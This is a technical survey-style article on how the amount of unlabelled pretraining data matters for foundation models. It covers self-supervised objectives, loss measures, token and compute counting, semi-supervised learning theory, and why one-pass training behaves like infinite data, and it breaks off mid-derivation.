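# Pretraining-data scale and the role of unlabelled data in foundation models

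## Unlabelled data, pretraining and how their amounts are measured

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that developers train once on a large, general collection of data and then adapt to many different tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind; others take in images or sound. The first stage of training is called pretraining, and it mostly uses unlabelled data, meaning text, images or recordings to which nobody has attached an answer. A photograph of a heron from the web is unlabelled until an annotator adds the label "heron", which makes it a labelled example. Labelling takes time and money, while raw text and images are plentiful, and this is the main reason pretraining exists.

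A downstream task is any task that people use the model for after pretraining, such as sorting customer complaints or finding tumours in scans. These tasks usually rely on the model's representation, the internal features (in practice a long list of numbers) that it computes from an input.

### Where the targets come from

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that its predictions get closer to known targets. Unlabelled data has no targets, so pretraining derives them from the data itself. Researchers call this self-supervised learning.

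Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If each word counts as one token, the sentence "She poured the tea into a cup" has seven. In next-token prediction, the model receives "She" and has to predict "poured", then receives "She poured" and has to predict "the", and so on up to "cup". This gives six predictions, and nobody has to label the text because the correct answer is always the next token in it. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 this way.

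Masked prediction hides tokens anywhere in the text. Given "She poured the ___ into a cup", the model has to predict "tea" from the words on both sides of the gap. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *BERT*, chose 15% of token positions at random for prediction. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a blank marker and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged, to reduce the mismatch with downstream text, where the marker never occurs. *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (2022) points out that a masked model learns from only about 15% of the tokens in each sequence, whereas a next-token model learns from all of them, so the number of training predictions the same text provides depends on the objective.

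Contrastive learning is one popular approach for images. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes a method called SimCLR, which takes two random crops of each image in a batch and distorts the colours and sharpness of each crop. The two altered views form a matching pair, and the model has to pick out each view's partner from all the other views in the batch. In a batch of 8,192 images, each view has one correct match and 16,382 wrong candidates. The colour distortion matters a good deal because crops of one photograph tend to share a palette, and without it a network can match them on palette alone while learning very little about what the photograph shows.

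Training on unlabelled data can still depend on human judgement, such as the decision that a dog with altered colours is still the same dog. Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*, describe such alterations as a way to encode knowledge of the domain. The choice of alteration partly determines what a model can learn from more data.

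### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction was. Suppose that text beginning "She poured the tea into a" can continue with only three words:

| Next word | True probability | Model's probability | Loss if this word comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| mug | 0.20 | 0.25 | 2 bits |
| bowl | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2 bits |

The loss on a single word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a confident correct prediction has a small loss and a confident wrong one has a large loss. The cross-entropy is the average loss, with each word's loss weighted by its true probability. If three possible words have true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and losses of 1, 2 and 2 bits, the cross-entropy is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.3 bits. The general formula is −Σ *p* log *q*, where *p* is a word's true probability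 and *q* is the probability the model gave it.

Even a model that predicted the true probabilities would have an average loss of about 1.16 bits, because the next word is uncertain. This minimum is the entropy of the true distribution. The remaining 0.14 bits of the model's 1.30-bit loss is the KL divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), which measures how far the model's probabilities (*q*) are from the true ones (*p*) and equals zero when they match. Cross-entropy is always the sum of entropy and KL divergence, here 1.30 = 1.16 + 0.14. Many papers use natural logarithms, which give these quantities in nats (0.90, 0.80 and 0.10).

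Nobody knows the true probabilities of English, so nobody can directly calculate a language model's KL divergence from them. Cross-entropy is easier to measure, by averaging the model's loss over text that people wrote. It equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the text distribution, which does not depend on the model. When cross-entropy on the same distribution falls by 0.05 bits, KL divergence therefore falls by the same amount.

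SimCLR's loss is also a cross-entropy, but over candidate views instead of a vocabulary. The model scores how similar two views are, divides the score by a constant called the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising. If a view of the dog has similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 and 0.2 to two views of a cat, and the temperature is 0.5, the partner gets probability e^1.8 / (e^1.8 + e^0.2 + e^0.4), about 0.69. The loss is then −ln 0.69, or 0.37 nats.

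### Loss on the sample and loss on the distribution

The table above assumed that the true probabilities were known, but training uses only a sample. The input distribution is the distribution from which unlabelled inputs are drawn. A model's population loss is its average loss over this whole distribution, and its empirical loss is its average loss over the sample. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), for instance, uses a population loss, defined as an expectation over the training data distribution.

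Empirical loss and population loss can differ greatly. Suppose the tea sentence occurs ten times in a corpus and happens to end in "cup" eight times, in "mug" twice and never in "bowl". A model that copies these frequencies has an empirical loss of 0.72 bits, lower than the 0.88 bits that the true probabilities would give on the same ten sentences. But its population loss is infinite, because it gives "bowl" a probability of zero and one in ten of these sentences in the population ends that way.

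Mixing a little uniform guessing into a model's predictions keeps its loss bounded, as Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) do in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. When uniform guessing makes up a tenth of the mixture, the copying model has a loss of 0.77 bits on the sample and 1.22 bits on the population. Its generalisation gap, the loss on unseen data minus the loss on the training data, is therefore 0.45 bits.

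Researchers estimate population loss by measuring loss on text held out of training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set aside 660 million of the 22.9 billion tokens in their main corpus as a test set.

### Using the model afterwards

The lightest form of further training freezes the pretrained model and fits a linear predictor, a weighted sum of the model's features, on labelled examples. Chen and colleagues did this with SimCLR on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and the top prediction was correct for 76.5% of images. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, takes the approach further with a single frozen image model of 6.7 billion parameters that supports tasks from classification to outlining objects.

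Fine-tuning continues the training and changes the pretrained parameters themselves. Devlin and colleagues added one small output layer for each task, then updated all the parameters using labelled sets of about 2,500 to 392,000 examples. This took much less computation than pretraining. Anyone with the pretrained model could replicate all their results in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's machine-learning processors.

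Prompting does not change the model's parameters. The user describes the task in text, perhaps with worked demonstrations, and the model continues the text. Brown and colleagues typically fitted 10 to 100 demonstrations into GPT-3's input. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several.

Fine-tuning, linear prediction and prompting differ in how much they can compensate for poor pretraining. Fine-tuning on 392,000 labelled examples can build features that the pretrained model lacks. A linear predictor can only reweight existing features, and a prompt adds very little data, so the results of both depend heavily on what the model learned from the unlabelled sample.

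### Counting data, parameters and compute

Statistical theory usually uses two counts, the number of unlabelled samples in pretraining (*m*) and the number of labelled samples for the downstream task (*n*). The interesting case is when *m* is much larger than *n*. Esser and colleagues illustrate this with points on two intersecting discs in three-dimensional space, keeping *n* at 15 and raising *m* from 10 to 1,000. A conventional classifier trained on only the 15 labelled points is about 70% accurate. Accuracy rises with *m* when using a self-supervised representation, but not when using kernel principal component analysis, an older unsupervised technique. At a much larger scale, the main part of the DINOv3 training set has *m* = 1,689 million images, which Siméoni and colleagues selected from about 17 billion.

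Language-model research uses different measures, where *N* is the number of parameters in the model, *U* is the number of distinct tokens available, and *D* is the number of tokens processed in training, including repeats. An epoch is one full pass over the data, so *D* equals *U* times the number of epochs. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this convention. In *Manacá-1B* (2026), which describes a Brazilian-Portuguese model, *U* is about 20.1 billion tokens and *D* is roughly 42 billion, so training took about two epochs.

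Large training runs rarely go through all their data the same number of times. GPT-3's sources held 499 billion tokens in total, and training processed 300 billion, an average of less than one epoch. Brown and colleagues sampled more heavily from the sources they thought were better, so the run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and covered less than half of the filtered web text.

*U* also depends on what counts as distinct. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 38.7 billion web pages when deduplicating data for the Allen Institute's open language model. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. They then reintroduced some repetition, with up to seven copies of the pages their classifier rated highest.

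Compute has a convenient rule of thumb, which Kaplan and colleagues derive by counting operations. To process one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass through the model costs about 2*N* operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, costs about twice as much again. That makes 6*N* per token and 6*ND* for the whole run. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens:

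6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 operations.

*ÜberWeb* (2026) lists Qwen3-8B, an open model from China, at 36 trillion tokens and 1.7 × 10^24 operations. It has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but took over five times the compute to train, entirely because *D* was larger. The rule is approximate and ignores a term that grows with the length of the input. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, *N* has to be the number of active parameters.

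The rule uses the total number of tokens processed, *D*, rather than the number of unique tokens, *U*. A repeated token takes as much compute to process as a new one, so readers cannot tell from a compute figure alone how much distinct text a model was trained on.

### Trillions of tokens, far fewer documents

The size of a corpus also depends on the unit. *Common Corpus* (2025), a collection of openly licensed and public-domain text, comes to about 1.9 trillion tokens but fewer than half a billion documents. Others show the same pattern:

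| Corpus | Documents | Tokens | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebText2 (Kaplan and colleagues) | 20.3 million | 22.9 billion | about 1,100 |
| *Manacá-1B* | 33.7 million | 20.1 billion | about 600 |
| *Common Corpus* | 487 million | 1.9 trillion | about 4,000 |
| Olmo 3 source pool (Ettinger and colleagues) | 10 billion | 9.3 trillion | about 930 |

Most statistical guarantees assume independent samples, but tokens within a document are not independent. For example, a document that has discussed herons for three paragraphs is more likely than a random one to mention birds again. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) therefore treats each whole document as one sample, which makes *m* the number of documents. Classical bounds on the generalisation gap shrink in proportion to 1/√*m*, so for WebText2, other things equal, counting documents makes the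 bound about 34 times looser than counting tokens would.

Lotfi and colleagues counted tokens instead of documents by using martingales, which can handle sequences where each step depends on the ones before. Document-level limits had been informative only for heavily compressed models that wrote ungrammatical text, whereas the token-level limits were informative for LLaMA2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that people used in practice. The token-level guarantee is narrower because it covers new continuations of contexts in the training data but not new contexts. Documents are also an imperfect unit, since two thirds of the web pages entering the Olmo 3 deduplication were exact copies of others.

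By any of these counts a corpus is a finite sample, but much of the field treats it as effectively unlimited. Siméoni and colleagues call the supply of images for self-supervised training "virtually unlimited". Classical formulas that predict a language model's loss from its size and data assume, as Xu and colleagues put it, that processed tokens "can be treated as fresh samples", although computing power is now growing faster than the supply of text. The infinite-data assumption, that the pretraining sample is so large that its finite size causes no error, is convenient for theory and may often be harmless. When can researchers safely ignore the finite size of a corpus, and what are the consequences when they can't?

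## Infinite unlabelled data as full knowledge of the inputs

Statisticians were treating unlabelled data as infinite long before foundation models existed. They were studying semi-supervised learning, in which a learner receives *n* labelled examples and *m* unlabelled ones from the same distribution, and wanted to know how many labels the unlabelled examples could save. With enough unlabelled examples, a learner can estimate the input distribution (how often each kind of input occurs) to any accuracy. Theorists therefore often give the learner this distribution, which removes *m* from the problem. Ben-David, Lu and Pál call this model "utopian" in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008). Later theories that assume a perfectly fitted language model make a similar simplification.

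### Labels that only name the classes

Suppose that two equally common bird species differ in one measurement. In each species it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for one species and on 2 for the other. From enough unlabelled measurements, a learner can work out both curves and place the best cutoff at 1, where they cross. It cannot tell from these measurements which curve belongs to which species, so it also needs a few labelled birds. Even the best cutoff misclassifies about 16% of birds because the curves overlap. The excess risk is the learner's error rate above this minimum.

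Castelli and Cover (1996), in *The relative value of labeled and unlabeled samples in pattern recognition*, analysed a mixture of this kind. Their learner knows the two curves, but not which class each belongs to or what share of the inputs each class makes up. Sinha and Belkin, in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, give the result as

excess risk = O(1/*m*) + exp(−λ*n* + o(*n*)).

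The first term shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*, and o(*n*) is a correction that grows more slowly than *n*. The rate λ is −ln(2√(η(1−η)) ∫√(*p*₁(*x*)*p*₂(*x*)) d*x*), where η is the share of the first class and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two curves. The integral measures their overlap, from 0 for curves that never overlap to 1 for identical ones. For the birds, the integral is e^−0.5 and λ is 0.5, so each further label multiplies the second term by about 0.61. Ten labels reduce it to 0.007 and twenty to 0.00005.

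With infinite unlabelled data, only the exponential term is left. With finite data, and leaving constants aside, the two terms are about equal when *m* is near e^(λ*n*), which is 22,000 unlabelled birds for twenty labels and 485 million for forty. The formula also requires *m* to grow faster than *n*³. The sample size needed to count as infinite therefore grows exponentially with the number of labels.

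Ratsaby and Venkatesh studied a harder version in which the learner must also estimate the centres of the bell curves from the unlabelled data. In Sinha and Belkin's restatement, the unlabelled term is of order *d*/*m*^(1/3), where *d* is the number of measurements per bird, so halving this term takes eight times as much unlabelled data.

All this assumes that the real curves have the form the learner expects. Sinha and Belkin found that when the real curves differ slightly from that form, the error still falls exponentially until the excess risk is about as large as the mismatch, then falls roughly as 1/√*n*. Beyond a certain point, more unlabelled data makes no difference, because it only determines the best-fitting wrong curves more precisely.

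### Learning with a fixed distribution

Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai published a more general treatment in 1991 that does not assume bell curves. The learner knows the input distribution exactly, and knows that the correct labels follow some rule from a given class. The distance between two rules is the probability that they disagree on a random input. If the learner can tolerate an error of ε, it doesn't need to consider every rule in the class. It can use a shortlist, called a cover, that includes a rule within distance ε/2 of each rule in the class.

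To choose a rule from a cover of *c* rules with an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, a learner needs only on the order of (log *c* + log(1/δ))/ε labels. Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019), in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*, compare this with the best general bound for a learner that does not know the distribution, which has the class's VC dimension in place of log *c*. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is by the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. Apart from a factor of log(1/ε), the cover bound is never worse, and for some distributions it is far better.

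To measure how much knowing the input distribution helps, one has to compare the informed learner with the best uninformed one. A lower bound for the informed learner alone does not show that the information was useful. Golovnev and colleagues give the example of a distribution that always produces the same input. The cover then has two rules, one for each label, and one labelled example is enough to choose between them. A learner that knew nothing about the distribution would also need only one example.

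### What the knowledge is worth

Ben-David and colleagues made this comparison for some very simple rules, such as labelling every number up to some cutoff positive and every number above it negative. The true cutoff must lie in the gap between the largest positive example and the smallest negative one. A supervised learner, which has only labelled data, can put its cutoff at the largest positive example. A learner that also knows the input distribution can do better by placing its cutoff so that half of the gap's probability lies on each side. For an error of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence, 691 labels are enough for the supervised learner and 381 for the one that knows the distribution. The ratio approaches two as the required confidence rises, and they proved that no other way of using the input distribution can do noticeably better.

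Their proof uses a "rescaling trick". Stretching some parts of the number line and squeezing others can turn any smooth distribution into a uniform one, and a cutoff rule is still a cutoff rule afterwards. An informed learner therefore needs the same number of labels for every smooth distribution, including ones with obvious clusters. Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that something similar holds for every class of rules, with a constant that depends on the class but not on the distribution or the target accuracy.

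*Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) largely confirmed this conjecture for classes with a finite VC dimension. A supervised learner allowed twice the error needs at most about VC dimension × log(1/ε) times as many labels as the informed learner. The paper also showed that the conjecture fails when the VC dimension is infinite, where the input distribution can determine whether learning is possible at all.

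In the construction, each input is a string of zeros and ones, and its label is the bit at one hidden position. When positions are ranked by how often they contain a 1, the *i*-th contains a 1 with probability 1/log₂(3 + *i*) (50%, 43%, 39% and so on), but a random shuffle hides which position has which frequency. Suppose the learner can accept an error of 10%. If it knows the frequencies, it can treat any position that contains a 1 less than 5% of the time as always zero. At most about a million positions then remain, however long the strings are. The number of labels needed depends on the logarithm of that figure (about 14), so a modest number is enough.

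A learner with only labelled strings has no such shortlist. In a long enough string, many positions match all the labels by coincidence, and the learner cannot tell which one is right. For any number of labels, there is a string length at which the learner does barely better than guessing. Golovnev and colleagues later found that the gap in a similar construction grows slowly but without limit, with the logarithm of the string length. They also proved that there is essentially no gap for the class of all possible rules. This makes sense because, if any labelling is allowed, the labels a learner has seen give it no information about the labels of other inputs.

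### Why a finite sample is different

Knowing a distribution is different from having a large sample from it. Darnstädt and colleagues cite a 1994 construction by Dudley and others in which a learner that knows the distribution can succeed but one with a finite unlabelled sample cannot. In Darnstädt and colleagues' own construction, the number of unlabelled strings needed to find the rare positions grows with the logarithm of the string length. That number is finite for any one distribution, but the problem allows strings of every length, so no number chosen in advance is enough for all lengths.

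Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, proved that this always happens. Write L(*n*, *m*) for the excess risk of the best possible algorithm on the worst distribution that the problem allows, given *n* labelled and *m* unlabelled examples. A problem is learnable if this risk goes to zero as *n* grows. The unlabelled sample can grow with *n* in any way, for instance as *n*² or 2^*n*, provided that the function *m*(*n*) does not depend on the unknown distribution. Their Theorem 1 states that a problem which is unlearnable from labelled data alone stays unlearnable whatever function one picks. The proof is short:

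1. Suppose that the semi-supervised learner does succeed, so that L(*n*, *m*(*n*)) goes to zero for some function *m*(*n*).
2. Give a supervised learner *n* + *m*(*n*) labelled examples. It can discard the labels of *m*(*n*) of them and run the same algorithm, so L(*n* + *m*(*n*), 0) ≤ L(*n*, *m*(*n*)).
3. The right-hand side goes to zero, so the supervised learner's risk must come arbitrarily close to zero at these larger sample sizes.
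4. More labelled examples can't raise the risk of the best algorithm, because it can ignore them. The supervised risk therefore goes to zero as well, and the problem was learnable from labels alone.

If the learner knows the whole distribution, step 2 fails, because no finite number of labelled examples contains that much information. Theorems about infinite unlabelled data can therefore guarantee something that no real corpus could provide.

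The theorem has limited bearing on practice because it concerns only whether the error eventually vanishes, and it treats a labelled example as no more expensive than an unlabelled one. A method that needs twenty labels and 22,000 unlabelled examples, where a supervised learner would need 22,000 labels, gains nothing by this standard, even though it would save money for anyone who has to pay for labels.

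A supervised learner can always discard labels, so a learner with 99 unlabelled examples for every labelled one can do no better than a supervised learner with 100 times as many labels. If the supervised risk falls as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of labelled examples, the unlabelled data can reduce it at most tenfold, however large *n* becomes. Unlabelled data can improve the rate itself only if the number of unlabelled examples, *m*, grows faster than in proportion to *n*.

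### Finite samples that do improve the rate

Göpfert and colleagues then looked for problems where a finite unlabelled sample does change the rate. They began with a problem that has two possible inputs, where the more common input is more likely to have the label 1. A learner that knows the input distribution can give the best answer without seeing any labels. A learner with a finite sample may struggle because the two inputs can be almost equally common. If one occurs 50.1% of the time and the other 49.9%, it takes around a million draws to tell which is more common. For any unlabelled sample size *m*, there are distributions so close to even that the learner is practically guessing. A wrong guess can still cause a large error, because the labels may depend strongly on the inputs even when the two frequencies are close. The worst-case risk falls as 1/√*n* with or without a finite unlabelled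 sample.

Göpfert and colleagues make the unlabelled data useful with a small change, setting the probability that an input has the label 1 equal to the probability of the input itself. When the two inputs have similar frequencies and are hard to tell apart, both labels are also nearly equally likely, so a wrong guess adds very little to the excess risk. The excess risk is at most about 1/√(*n* + *m*). With 100 labels and 10,000 unlabelled examples, this bound is about 0.01, compared with roughly 0.1 for the labels alone. Setting *m* to *n*² improves the rate from 1/√*n* to 1/*n*.

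This example is odd because the learner never needs a label. To make labels matter, Göpfert and colleagues drew half of the inputs from this example and half from an ordinary noise-free problem in which unlabelled data does not affect the rate. The supervised rate for the combined problem is 1/√*n*, and the semi-supervised rate is 1/*n* once *m* reaches *n*². More unlabelled data does not improve the rate further. Göpfert and colleagues describe their examples as artificial and leave open whether such conditions occur naturally.

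### Performing well and knowing it

Even when a learner does well, nobody may be able to tell in advance that it will. Dughmi and Pour (2026), in *Relatively Smart*, illustrate this with an example that is easy to follow with a million points. Every rule that the problem allows gives the same label to all but at most 1,000 of them, and each point is equally likely to come up. The learner looks at one labelled point and predicts that label for everything. At least 999 times in 1,000 it will have seen the majority label, and then it errs at most about one time in a thousand. (Including the unlucky case, in which it is nearly always wrong, raises the average to about two in a thousand.)

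That figure depends on the points being equally likely. If the 1,000 exceptions came up more often than the others, the learner would do worse and could not detect this from a single label. Unlabelled data can rule this out, but according to Dughmi and Pour, doing so takes on the order of 1,000 samples, the square root of the number of points.

The reason is the birthday paradox. Suppose that the inputs come from only 100,000 of the million points, and that all the exceptions are among them. The error rate is then 1%, ten times as high. The only sign of this in the unlabelled data is that points repeat more often. A sample of 100 contains on average 0.005 repeated pairs if the inputs come from all million points and 0.05 if they come from only 100,000, so in either case there will almost certainly be none. In a sample of 1,000 the averages are 0.5 and 5, and the two cases start to become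 distinguishable.

A learner with infinite unlabelled data would know the distribution and could check any such guarantee without more data, so the infinite-data assumption completely hides what checking requires. Dughmi and Pour suggest comparing supervised learners only with guarantees that can be certified from unlabelled data. The certificate must not, on average, understate the error under any distribution that the problem allows. A learner that uses only labelled data can match all of these guarantees, up to a constant factor and a small additive error, if it has roughly the square of the number of examples. They also proved that no supervised learner can do this with substantially fewer examples. In their view, the earlier impossibility results arose because the informed learner received credit for guarantees it could not have certified.

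### The link between inputs and labels

Large gains from unlabelled data always depend on some connection between the inputs and the labels. Göpfert and colleagues show why using two problems with identical inputs, one with labels that lean slightly towards 1 and the other with labels that lean slightly towards 0. Unlabelled data looks the same in both, so only labels can tell them apart, and the learner needs as many labels as it would if it knew nothing about the inputs. Mey and Loog (2020) describe Seeger's Bayesian version of the argument in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*. If the input distribution and the labelling rule are drawn independently, seeing more inputs should not change one's beliefs about the rule.

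The connection between the inputs and the correct rule can be quite indirect. In the bit-string problem, any of the allowed distributions can occur with any of the rules, so the inputs are not evidence for one rule over another. The learner can still use them to identify rules so close to "always zero" that it can ignore them. Mey and Loog note that this works only because the construction excludes distributions in which every position is equally active.

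More often, researchers assume a direct link between the distribution of inputs and their labels. Under the cluster assumption, inputs in the same cluster tend to have the same label. Under one form of the manifold assumption, labels change gradually along some curve or surface on which the inputs lie. Mey and Loog illustrate the manifold assumption with an example from Niyogi, in which the inputs lie on a closed loop of unknown shape and the labels divide it into two arcs. A learner that knows the loop only has to find the two points where the label changes. A learner that doesn't know the loop has to consider every possible one, and it cannot learn because some loop fits any set of labels.

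Whether unlabelled data helps may also depend on the direction of cause and effect. Mey and Loog report an argument by Schölkopf and others that the distribution of inputs is informative about the labelling when the label causes the input, but not when the input causes the label. For example, a disease causes its symptoms, so unlabelled records of symptoms could help a learner to diagnose it, while unlabelled records of its causes would not.

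When the inputs and labels are strongly linked, unlabelled data can be about as good as labelled data. Zhu (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning*, considers problems in which the same parameters determine both. With *n* labelled and *m* unlabelled examples, the excess risk under certain conditions falls as 1/*n*² when *m* grows in proportion to *n*², compared with 1/*n* for labelled data alone.

A plausible link between inputs and labels can still mislead. The cluster assumption is commonly applied by putting the cutoff where inputs are rarest, in the valley between two clusters. This fails completely for the two species of birds, an example Ben-David and colleagues use, because the two curves add up to a single hump and the best cutoff is at its peak. In another of their examples, one bell curve is wider than the other and there is a valley, but a cutoff there errs about a quarter more often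 than the best one. They also constructed a case in which a cutoff in the valley errs twice as often as the best one, and unlimited unlabelled data would only locate that valley more exactly.

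## Why a single pass over a huge corpus behaves like infinite data

Language-model developers treat their data as infinite when a corpus is so large that training ends before going through all the text once, because every batch is then new to the model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) calls this the "infinite data regime" and defines it as requiring only that the corpus contain more tokens than the training run will process. Theories about fully informed learners do not explain this practice, because they assume the learner has the exact input distribution, which nobody can give a real learner.

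### What a fresh batch measures

Let *w* be the model's parameters at some point in training and L(*w*) its population loss. The next batch contains *B* examples drawn independently from the input distribution.

1. The parameters *w* depend only on earlier batches, which have no connection with the new examples. Knowing *w* therefore gives no hint of which examples come next.
2. The expected loss on each new example is L(*w*), so the expected average loss over the batch is also L(*w*).
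3. The gradient, which gives the direction for changing the parameters, is an average over the batch too. Its expected value is the gradient of L(*w*).

These gradient estimates are unbiased. They can be noisy, with noise that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*B*, but a training run that follows them is descending on the population loss even though it never sees the whole population. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) described learning from an endless stream as gradient descent on the generalisation error. *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks* (2018) says the method assumes "access to infinite data", but the learner cannot use it all at once.

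The copying model from the tea example shows why memorising does not help. Its expected loss on ten new sentences is the full population loss of 1.22 bits, because what it memorised about the old sentences is useful only if they appear again.

The loss on a batch is an unbiased estimate only before the model trains on that batch. In a second epoch, the parameters already reflect every example, so step 1 of the argument fails. Aitchison (2024) also points out in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* that a second epoch draws examples from the finite training set, where repeats are common, rather than from the process that produced the data.

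In a one-pass run, the training curve therefore also serves as a test curve. Hoffmann and colleagues relied on this when they used smoothed training loss instead of test loss to fit their formulas to more than 400 models.

### No gap, but still not enough data

Even when the loss is measured without bias, it may not be as low as it could be. Suppose a learner uses a single number *w* to predict a quantity with a variance of 1, and its loss is the squared error. This problem is convex, with a single minimum at the true mean. The learner goes through *m* samples once, moving *w* a fraction 1/*t* of the way towards the *t*-th sample. This is gradient descent with a shrinking step, and it keeps *w* equal to the average of the samples so far. After all *m* samples, the expected squared distance between that average and the true mean is 1/*m*, so the expected population loss is 1 + 1/*m*.

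| Samples used | Expected loss on the next sample | Expected population loss | Expected loss on the samples already used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 1.001 | 0.999 |

The loss on the next sample matches the population loss in every row, so the training curve would show no generalisation gap. Yet the excess risk falls tenfold with every tenfold increase in data. In a one-pass run, a shortage of data raises training and test loss together. This is why Hoffmann and colleagues, although they place themselves in the infinite-data regime, include a term in their loss formula that shrinks as the number of training tokens grows.

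The last column of the table shows the result of testing the finished model on old samples. This result is too low here, but it can also be far too high. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) analyses a regression problem in which each input has one useful coordinate and many irrelevant ones. Suppose there are 1,000 irrelevant coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and the useful one has a variance of 100. A model that starts at zero has a squared error of 1, both on its first training example and on average over new inputs. After one gradient step of the best size, its error on new inputs falls to 0.09, but its error on the training example rises to 81, because it predicts 10 where the answer is 1. This happens because the step copies the example's irrelevant values into the weights. When the model sees that example again, the values all match the weights and their contributions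 add up, whereas the irrelevant values in a new input are unrelated to the weights and their contributions largely cancel out. The set-up is deliberately artificial, but it shows that testing on old examples is an unreliable way to judge even whether training is going well.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters that saw most of its data about once. They matched groups of training texts with similar benchmark questions and found that accuracy on the questions often jumped well after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off. Some of the jump comes from their method, because they grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them consistently. The delay is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that a flat loss on some texts is no reason to stop training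 on others.

### The Deep Bootstrap experiments

If a model trains for a fixed number of steps, how much does it matter whether the examples are fresh? Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, tested this directly on image classifiers, which learn from labelled data. In what they called the Real World, a network went through 50,000 images 100 times. In the Ideal World, the same network took the same number of steps with the same settings, but went through 5 million different images once. They then split the test error in an unusual way:

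Real World test error = Ideal World test error + bootstrap error.

The bootstrap error is the additional error caused by reusing examples. It is named after a statistical technique that resamples a finite data set to approximate drawing from the population.

No natural data set of this kind had 5 million labelled images, so Nakkiran and colleagues made one, called CIFAR-5m. They used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, to produce 6 million similar pictures, and labelled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate. They also built a task from real photographs, ImageNet-DogBird, in which the network distinguishes hunting dogs from birds. With only 155,000 photographs, they could not run a true Ideal World, so they compared 120 passes over 10,000 images with just under eight passes over the full set, randomly cropping and flipping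 the images each time.

The comparison used soft-error, which is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class. On CIFAR-5m, the two worlds ended with similar soft-error for several types of standard network, although the Ideal World had 100 times as many distinct images. For 500 randomly chosen network designs, the difference was often within 3%, even though the ordinary gap between training and test error was large in many of the same runs. Networks that learned quickly from fresh images also did well with reused images.

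The comparison stops when the Real World network gets fewer than 1% of its training images wrong. After that, it has almost nothing left to learn from them, while the Ideal World network keeps improving. A larger training set helped mainly by delaying this point, and secondarily by narrowing the gap between the two networks. The experiments therefore show only that reusing images does little harm until the network has nearly fitted its training set, not that 50,000 images are as good as 5 million.

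The bootstrap error was larger with small training sets and without random cropping and flipping. It was also large in a simple linear regression with 20 samples and 1,000 dimensions, where the labels followed an exact linear rule. The model could learn that rule from fresh data but not from 20 reused samples. The bootstrap error was small when the labels were only the sign of the linear function, which a linear model cannot reproduce however much data it has.

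The most important exception for language models is that the test loss, unlike the soft-error, "diverges drastically" between the two worlds. A network that has fitted its training images keeps growing more confident, and cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Pretraining uses cross-entropy, so we cannot assume that the small differences in soft-error carry over to it.

### A bound on the gap for language models

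Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, looked for a mathematical reason why the gap is so small in language-model pretraining. They split the test loss into three parts:

- the irreducible error, which is the entropy of the text;
- the approximation gap, which is the finished model's training loss minus the irreducible error;
- the generalisation gap.

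For the average of ten samples in the table above, the three parts are 1, −0.1 (the approximation gap) and 0.2 (the generalisation gap). In a large language model, the approximation gap is positive and much larger than the generalisation gap. If training ends before the model has learned all it could, most of the shortfall is in the approximation gap, which a theorem about the generalisation gap does not measure.

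Their bound treats a model as a compressed file. A model that fits into few bits per training token has little room to store accidents of the training data. With *N* parameters, *D* tokens and *b* bits per parameter, the complexity *C* is about (*N*/*D*) × *b* × ln 2. Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with 20 tokens per parameter, 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which makes *C* roughly 1/9:

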